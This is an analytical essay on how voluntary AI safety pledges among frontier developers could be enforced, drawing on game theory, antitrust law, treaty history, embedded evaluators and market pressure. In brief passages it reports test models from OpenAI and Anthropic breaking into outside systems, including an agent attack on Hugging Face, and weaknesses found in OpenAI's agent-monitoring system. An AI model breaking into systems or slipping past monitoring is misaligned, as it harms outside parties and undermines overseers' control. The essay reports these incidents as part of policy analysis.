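The two models differ in whether they assume a company can respond to what its rival does. In Gan's model, companies choose only once, so no company can punish a breach. This is like making k infinite in the worked example, which reduces the deepest sustainable pledge to zero. Gan's model therefore shows what happens without retaliation, not that retaliation fails. Gan acknowledges that allowing strategies to change over time could alter the result.

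Real companies watch each other's launches and can move computing power between projects in response, so the assumption of one fixed choice is too strict. But Gan's finish line may be more realistic than Fudenberg and Koh's endless competition. In Gan's main scenario, the second half of the progress happens in the last three of the 18 months. A rival that took four months to discover a breach during that period would find out only after the race had ended.

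Both models also count a catastrophe only as lost business for the companies. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back. But both models assume that the companies agree about the danger, and some company leaders evidently don't.

### What competition law allows

States can write penalties into a treaty, as the members of the World Trade Organization did. Companies that did the same might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that when competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs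 the benefits for competition against the harm.

An agreement to pause development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- Each company decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- Companies sign a contract to pause whenever any of them finds a dangerous capability. This carries a considerable risk that a court will condemn it outright.
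- Each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor finds a danger in its own or a competitor's model. A court could still treat this as a joint limit on output. The companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

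The argument for leniency in the auditor version draws on a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play without agreeing on rules, but it still struck down the limits on broadcasts. Felstead also notes that courts sometimes hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright, so nobody can be sure how they would treat a safety pause.

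AI companies that together cut off a rival for breaking a safety pledge would risk violating antitrust law. In the 1930s, American dress manufacturers formed a guild that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of its members' designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books and fined members that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild and rejected its defence that it was only fighting a harmful practice. Later decisions treat some joint refusals to deal more leniently.

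Official guidance leaves much of this open. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 24-year-old joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that such collaboration can benefit consumers. The 2025 Department of Justice guidance that Gan cites applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This may help companies that write safety standards together, but it doesn't clearly extend to an agreement to slow down.

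The White House Accord does not remove the risk either. Gan notes that the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Officials can't grant immunity by informally approving a scheme. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940 from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a friendly federal administration is only partial protection.

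The law therefore leaves companies free to retaliate separately but discourages them from agreeing in advance to do so. Fudenberg and Koh's threat, in which each company watches the other and races if the other does, needs no contract, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat parallel behaviour without an agreement as a violation. But where racing and pacing are both possible, each company needs to be confident that the other will hold back. The easiest way to gain that confidence is to talk, and even a groundless fear of prosecution may stop companies from talking.

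### The September 2026 exchange on outside evaluators

The recent calls to slow AI development came partly from inside the industry. By mid-September 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, it proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Critics of such proposals say government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

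Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would match the commitment. Evaluators don't slow any company down by themselves, but they could reveal a breach sooner. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as the kind of evaluator that could make restraint easier to sustain.

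Anthropic has largely done what it promised, though so far with one evaluator. On 18 September, the consulting firm Accenture became its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR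 may publicly question them.

The other partnerships give evaluators less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's arrangement was also at an early stage in October, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so it has a reason not to upset Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and access to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns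 from rewards. The others have narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
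- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings.

This falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons.

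OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the Accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms, though OpenAI has not missed any deadline Altman set. Anthropic could retaliate only by removing its own evaluators, which would hide its conduct from rivals and would not obviously harm OpenAI.

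### How much embedded evaluators can detect

Early results suggest that deep access finds things outsiders would miss. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A rival deciding whether to retaliate can't use detailed findings that stay inside the company.

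Evaluators also have limited time. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Visits of six weeks or four months are clearly better, but a company could still breach a pledge after the evaluators leave.

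Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Present audits are therefore better at catching careless companies than the dishonest ones that most concern the enforcement school.

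Evaluators also depend on the companies they watch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because it needs access to their unreleased models. An evaluator that reported a serious breach might lose that access.

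METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it something like the shared auditor in Felstead's third version, but neither company has promised to pause if METR finds a danger at the other. Without such a promise, the arrangement is further from being an illegal agreement. A bad report on one company would also not automatically trigger a penalty from the other, which would have to decide for itself whether and how to respond.

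## Competitors that never signed

Even if METR found every breach at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies would still compete with developers that had promised nothing. Treaties also have non-signatories, but new countries rarely appear. The newest member of the United Nations, South Sudan, joined in 2011. In July 2023, the month when the first seven companies made the White House commitments, Elon Musk announced xAI and Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A pledge that covers every leading developer when it is signed can miss some two years later, even if nobody has broken it or withdrawn.

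### How an outsider weakens a pledge

Companies that never signed a safety pledge can undermine it most directly by taking customers from those that did. If a signatory holds back a model for three months to fix its safeguards, its customers can buy from a non-signatory in the meantime. States also lose business when factories move to countries with looser rules, but a company that loses enough customers can close, which ends its pledge.

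A company that never signed can also cause the harm that the signatories hoped to prevent. This matters most for misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it. It matters less for accidents inside a company or the theft of its weights. A signatory that guards its weights well removes one source of danger, whatever its competitors do.

Each company that enters the market without signing, or that leaves the pledge, reduces what the remaining signatories gain from one another's restraint, which gives them a reason to quit too. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

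Suppose that, in the previous section's example of two companies, outsiders reduce the benefit each signatory gets from the other's restraint to a share s of its original value, while the cost of keeping the pledge stays the same. The best depth falls from B/(2C) to sB/(2C), and the deepest pledge that holds falls from δᵏ × B/C to δᵏ × sB/C. The table uses the earlier case of insecure companies (δ = 0.76) that notice a breach after four periods. The last row adds a cost of 0.1 per unit of depth from losing customers to outsiders.

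| | Best depth | Deepest pledge that holds | Gain per period from that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Outsiders leave 60 percent of the benefit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The same, and customers leave too | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the signatories lose 40 percent of the benefit, their gain falls by about 64 percent, because the benefit shrinks and the pledge also has to become shallower. If the cost of lost customers were 0.2 instead of 0.1, these companies could sustain almost no pledge.

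The formula treats s as fixed, but in practice a deeper pledge gives outsiders a larger advantage, so s should fall as depth rises. The formula also leaves out how outsiders react to restraint. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the commercial prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and speed up if it is small. Finally, the formula leaves out the public's losses, which could be much larger than the signatories' if an outsider's model caused a disaster.

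### Whether a broad pledge has to be shallow

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties, where a state that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of the outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, states meet repeatedly and can punish cheating, but only with punishments they would not later agree to call off. In both models, a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource.

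In a simplified example, ten companies each choose how much safety work to do. A disaster anywhere would damage the whole industry, so each unit of work is worth 1 to every company. Doing q units costs a company q²/2. A company acting only in its own interest does one unit, but if n companies act in their joint interest, each does n units.

- If nobody cooperates, each company ends up with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.
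- If all ten cooperate, each ends up with 100 − 50 = 50.
- If one then leaves, the other nine do nine units each, and the one that left ends up with 82 − 0.5 = 81.5.

So every member of the full group would do better by leaving while the others stay. The same is true of any group of four or more. With three members, a company gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the group can just hold together, but the payoff is only slightly better than with no cooperation. Even with a hundred companies, the largest group that can hold together is still three. The example assumes that the remaining members don't punish a departure and only relax their own terms.

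If outsiders are this hard to bring in, signatories might offer easier terms. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that, contrary to the usual view, this makes the agreement shallower for everyone only if all members must adopt an identical policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution, vote on one limit for all. If all eleven join, the limit suits the sixth state. If only the five most willing join, it suits the third and is stricter.

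Gilligan then let each state have its own limit. In a numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2. Under a treaty among all five, the reluctant state emits 1.34 units, three of the others emit 0.11 each, and the fourth, which gets better terms because it proposes the treaty, emits 0.51. The total is about 2.2 units. If the four keener states exclude the fifth, three of them emit 0.33 each and the total is about 3.5. The others value the reluctant state's small cut enough to make deeper cuts in return.

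The history of treaties partly supports Gilligan. The GATT's founders admitted some very protectionist states, such as India, apparently without worrying that they would dilute the agreement. Euro members must share one monetary policy, and governments did set strict entry conditions for the euro and discuss letting a hard core of countries go first. But Gilligan's result assumes that if any invited state refuses, no treaty happens in that round and bargaining continues, which he acknowledged as a limitation. In his example, the reluctant state would be better off outside while the others cut, and it signs only because refusing would delay everyone's cuts.

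The Seoul AI summit would have gone ahead even if any one company had declined to sign. The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, which resembles Gilligan's flexible limits, but no company accepted a stricter threshold in exchange for another company doing the same. The flexibility brought in more signatories without the exchange that makes his broad treaty deep.

Later agreements may be different. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that larger groups of states cooperate less deeply in their first trade agreement because their preferences differ more, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. The White House Accord is a follow-up for most of its signatories, and it has six signatories, compared with the twenty that eventually joined in Seoul. If the smaller group made a deeper agreement,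 the evidence should be in what the external auditors are allowed to examine.

### What kept states in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol attracted wide membership partly because countries that stayed out risked losing trade. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that it bans trade between parties and non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contain them. The parties never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because the ban would have protected the parties from production moving abroad. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs, about $2.27 billion by July 2007.

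The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such threat. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move there, and they insisted on generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests before they would join. Even on these easier terms, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target. Barrett argues more generally that a treaty has to get states to join, to comply and to change their behaviour substantially, and that fixing one problem usually makes the others harder.

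Three things might play the part of Montreal's trade ban for AI.

A government could adopt a rule to buy AI only from companies that have made a pledge. Barrett warns that such restrictions must also apply to members that fail to comply, or joining becomes a way to avoid the obligation. A buyer that only checked for a signature would have accepted the eight companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul and never published one. The rule also would not affect consumers or people who download a model for free.

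**Cloud and chip access.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power used by AI developers, and Nvidia makes the chips. All four have signed at least one pledge, so in principle they could refuse to supply developers that never signed. A joint refusal would carry the antitrust risk described in the previous section, and it would alarm the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees the main competitive danger in AI in chips, power and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze developers. Refusing supply would also come too late once a developer had trained a model and published its weights.

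The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models who don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same legal obligations. Meta, which has signed all three of the joint pledges described earlier, declined to sign the code in July 2025. California goes further and requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, regardless of what it has pledged.

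Law comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's approach, but it faces a similar problem. The protocol's negotiators intended to ban trade in goods made using the chemicals, even if the goods contained none, but experts found this impracticable. A regulator that tests a foreign AI model would likewise learn little about how the developer behaved while building it.

### Who is outside

The table shows which leading developers have joined each of four joint pledges. The Chinese pledge dates from December 2024, when seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance.

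| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Chinese commitments 2024 | White House Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No |

Every company in the table has joined at least one pledge, so "outsider" here means a company that has not joined a particular pledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them, including with red-teaming and alignment checks. An updated version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, without publishing the results. If these companies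 keep their own promises, outsiders reduce the value of the Seoul pledge by less than its list of signatories suggests. But Zhang and colleagues describe nothing in the Chinese text like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks remain too high.

Many of the models that worry signatories are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run the model. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

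That estimate suggests that if the leading companies keep a pledge to stop their models from helping with a certain kind of attack, an open-weight model of similar ability may be available about four months later. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, so the delay is useful against cyberattacks. It would do much less against a new pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

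The real gap could be wider than four months, because open-weight developers may train their models to do well on the tests used for comparison, and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. Some open-weight developers did sign. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu have all published weights, and all three signed in Seoul.

Openness could even slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan concedes that real releases fall well short of this, because companies publish late and keep some research private. Publishing a finished model also reveals much less than publishing the findings behind it.

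### The case for a small group

Outsiders may not matter much, because very few companies can reach the frontier. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and a company that can't afford it poses little threat to those that can. If so, the five or six leaders could make a deep pledge among themselves, like the small, strict treaties that Downs recommended.

Gan's model gives some support to keeping the group small. When two companies race, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to making its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. In the main scenario of three companies, each devotes 50 percent and the chance is 75 percent. With four or five, each devotes 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. Each extra company gives the others another rival to win the prize from, and each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. These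 percentages are illustrative and assume that all the companies are equally capable. If each extra developer adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

Ferguson, by contrast, called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026 and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. Both views can be right, because matching last year's best model can become cheaper while building the next one becomes more expensive. Which view matters depends on the pledge. A promise about pace concerns the few companies at the front, while a promise not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon concerns a fixed level of ability, which many companies may eventually reach.

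A four-month gap would also matter more in a fast race. Half of the progress in Gan's main scenario comes in the last three months, so a competitor four months behind at the end would have made less than half of it. A pledge among the leaders would then cover most of the danger, provided that the gap stayed at four months.

### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended

Even a small group has to stay together, and a recent banking case shows how quickly companies can leave. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under a United Nations programme. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members, but the world's four largest banks, all Chinese, never joined.

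American opponents attacked the alliance as a cartel. In October 2022, the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The banks were not defendants, but the same legal theory could have applied to them. Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December. By 7 January 2025, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had left too. The largest Canadian banks followed within weeks, and several Japanese banks by the spring.

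In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the terms, accepting targets in line with "well below" 2°C of warming instead of requiring 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. In October the members voted to end the alliance in its existing form.

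Antitrust threats were probably a major cause, since the banks most exposed to American state politics left first. But all six American banks left between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration, when politics was turning against climate policy and high energy prices had made lending to oil and gas companies more attractive. No court had ruled that the alliance broke the law. The threats applied more to membership than to conduct, which may be why easier terms didn't help. A bank could keep the same target after leaving, and several said they would, but Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal less than three months after it left.

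The Barclays explanation matches the third way outsiders weaken a pledge. Each departure made membership less valuable to the remaining banks, including some that had at first shown no sign of wanting to leave. An AI pledge has fewer members, so a single departure would matter more. The American president supports the Accord, which should protect its signatories from federal hostility for now. The banks also had government encouragement when they founded their alliance, and it lasted less than four years in the United States.

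### The charge that pledges protect the incumbents

Turning a pledge into law would remove most of the outsiders' advantage. Critics say the signatories want this in order to burden smaller rivals. FTC chair Ferguson made the charge in September 2026, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for both a slower pace of development and antitrust permission to coordinate it. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson said companies asking for both regulations and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies can't be allowed to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

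The newsletter AI Central applied the charge to the Accord, which says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. It argues that the signatories already have the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the four layers require, while open-weight developers and smaller competitors would have to pay to build them. This is a good point, because a rule that is shallow for the companies that wrote it can be deep for those that have to follow it later.

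One reply is that a law can exempt small companies, as California does by requiring only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. The signatories also didn't all ask for the same thing. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Some critics have commercial interests too. Cohere competes with the signatories, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

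Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also distrusts the large companies, but she sees their influence as a reason for Congress to write the rules. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by big technology companies a proven failure and asked Congress to help regulate AI.

A rule that helps incumbents can still be a good rule. Barrett notes that the companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals were also the best placed to make the substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol opened new markets for them as it closed the old ones. The companies profited from a ban that also helped the ozone layer. But that ban applied directly to the chemicals that did the damage. A law that only required every developer to have an audit team and a board committee could burden small rivals without making any model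 safer. Small companies would have less reason to complain about a law that applied its strictest duties only to models with specified dangerous abilities, because most of them would not have such a model.

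## Customers, investors, employees and insurers as enforcers

A company that breaks a safety pledge could suffer for it without any new law. Its customers can leave, its investors can sell, its employees can resign and its insurers can refuse cover, all without dropping any safeguards. States rarely face this kind of pressure. To explain compliance, treaty scholars rely more on reputation, the idea that a state that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later.

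### How far a bad reputation spreads

Chayes and Chayes thought fear for its reputation could deter a state about as strongly as fear of retaliation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubted this because the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others. The United States, for example, fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation dealt with it according to their own experience. If one broken treaty made a state look unreliable everywhere, states would hardly ever break one, and each would be about equally reliable in all its agreements.

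Downs and Jones explain this by the changing burden of keeping a promise. A recession can make a tariff cut painful to keep but barely affect a treaty on pesticides. A state breaks an agreement when the burden of keeping it exceeds what the agreement is worth to that state. Other states can therefore learn from a breach only about agreements that face similar pressures and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. Breaking a fishing treaty with a small neighbour is weak evidence that a state would abandon a military alliance. Downs and Jones concluded that reputation supports trade and security agreements most, and environmental and human rights agreements least.

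By this reasoning, breaking one safety promise should damage trust in a company's other safety promises more than breaking one treaty damages trust in a state's other treaties. When a rival launches a better model, every promise that takes time becomes harder to keep, whether it concerns testing, security or delay. Someone who learns that a company rushed its biological tests under that pressure has good reason to doubt its other tests. But they learn little about whether it will honor its commercial contracts, which it values more than a pledge that brings in no money. A bank that buys AI tools can therefore ignore a broken safety pledge and still expect good service.

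Downs and Jones also expect new states to guard their reputations more carefully, because nobody yet knows which kinds of commitments they keep. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, resemble new states. Anthropic has also built its brand on safety, so breaking a pledge might affect how people see everything it sells. Google and Meta are more like old states, since a broken AI pledge would hardly change what advertisers think of them.

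The damage can also spread to other companies. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could hurt the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, competitors that kept their word bear part of the harm from a careless company's accident, which gives that company less reason to be careful.

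### Customers

Customers mostly see the product they use. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure works much better against accidents involving a company's product than against other accidents. Customers may well leave a company that leaks their data, but they have less reason to leave one that skipped a safety test for biological weapons risks, because the product works just as well.

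In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside systems, so sales in the following months might show whether customers cared. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, at nearly $70 billion in late September. If both figures are right, revenue grew by up to 75 percent in under seven weeks. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue rose 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

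These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but they can't show how many left or never came:

- Both OpenAI figures date from after the first disclosures, so neither is a true "before". They may also define revenue differently.
- OpenAI launched a much stronger model, Astra, in early September.
- The two leading companies disclosed incidents in the same month, so a customer who wanted a developer with a clean record had fewer places to go.
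- Demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the incidents.

Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to unpopular models, a stronger competitor and the data retention terms on one of its products. Data retention affects customers directly, which fits Trout's distinction. The incidents were accidents, so even a clear drop in sales would not show how customers respond to a deliberately broken pledge.

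In the clearest case of a customer reacting to a company's safety limits, the customer punished the company for keeping them. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

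### Investors

Shareholders can sell, vote or sue, and early backers can write conditions into their investment. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a prospectus that devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The company told investors that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand and results, and that competitors might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

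These warnings are weak evidence of discipline. Listing a danger in a prospectus makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid it, so companies have a reason to list nearly every danger. The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti also objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors.

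The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new pledge that the company would pace the training and deployment of its models for as long as safety required and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei set no condition about competitors in that passage, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally and slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because a company has more to lose from a misleading prospectus than from a vague speech.

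One public investor tried to use its influence. On 15 October Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Anthropic reportedly contacted him, but went public five weeks later. The funds had about $7 million of their $330 billion at stake, or 0.002 percent. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* explains that they will also find it hard to sell their shares, because they track a stock index that Anthropic is likely to join, which would make them automatic long-term shareholders.

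Index investors may still have the best reasons to want deep pledges. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy loses money when an AI company harms other businesses, while someone who owns only Anthropic shares loses only if the harm also hurts Anthropic. But no index fund is known to have pressed a developer to keep a particular pledge.

No shareholder suit over a broken AI safety pledge seems to have become public. The suits in the news in late 2026 came from states and nonprofit groups. This may change now that Anthropic has public shareholders and OpenAI is expected to list in 2027. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance profit against a social mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision in which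 they had no personal interest, so a suit over a rushed launch would be hard to win.

Funding terms may push companies towards breaking their pledges. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power by Mowshowitz's estimate, and some $900 billion according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal twelve or thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on financing agreements. A long safety delay could cause such a slowdown.

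Anthropic's main protection against such pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of its seven directors. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trust's control (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

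### Employees

Employees are the most likely to notice a breach, and they also have bargaining power because frontier developers compete hard to hire them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. The board agreed within days. No customer or investor has publicly shown comparable power over a developer, but the employees used theirs to bring back their chief executive, not to defend a safety promise.

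Staff have also exposed a broken pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, from unnamed sources, that the team, which OpenAI had already disbanded, had never received its fifth. The pledge specified an amount, the team could see that it had not received it, and the failure made headlines. Still, investors valued the company at $157 billion that October, nearly twice its value at the start of the year.

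The largest collective action so far was "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' appeal to the American government mentioned earlier. More than 1,100 people had signed it when it appeared in July 2026, but they did not accuse their employers of breaking a pledge. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

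Amodei's essay on pacing and his promise of embedded evaluators followed later that month. The timing suggests that staff pressure helped, although the July incidents and possible regulation also gave companies reasons to act. After leaving, Coxon had fewer ways to influence Anthropic. On the day the company went public, he protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

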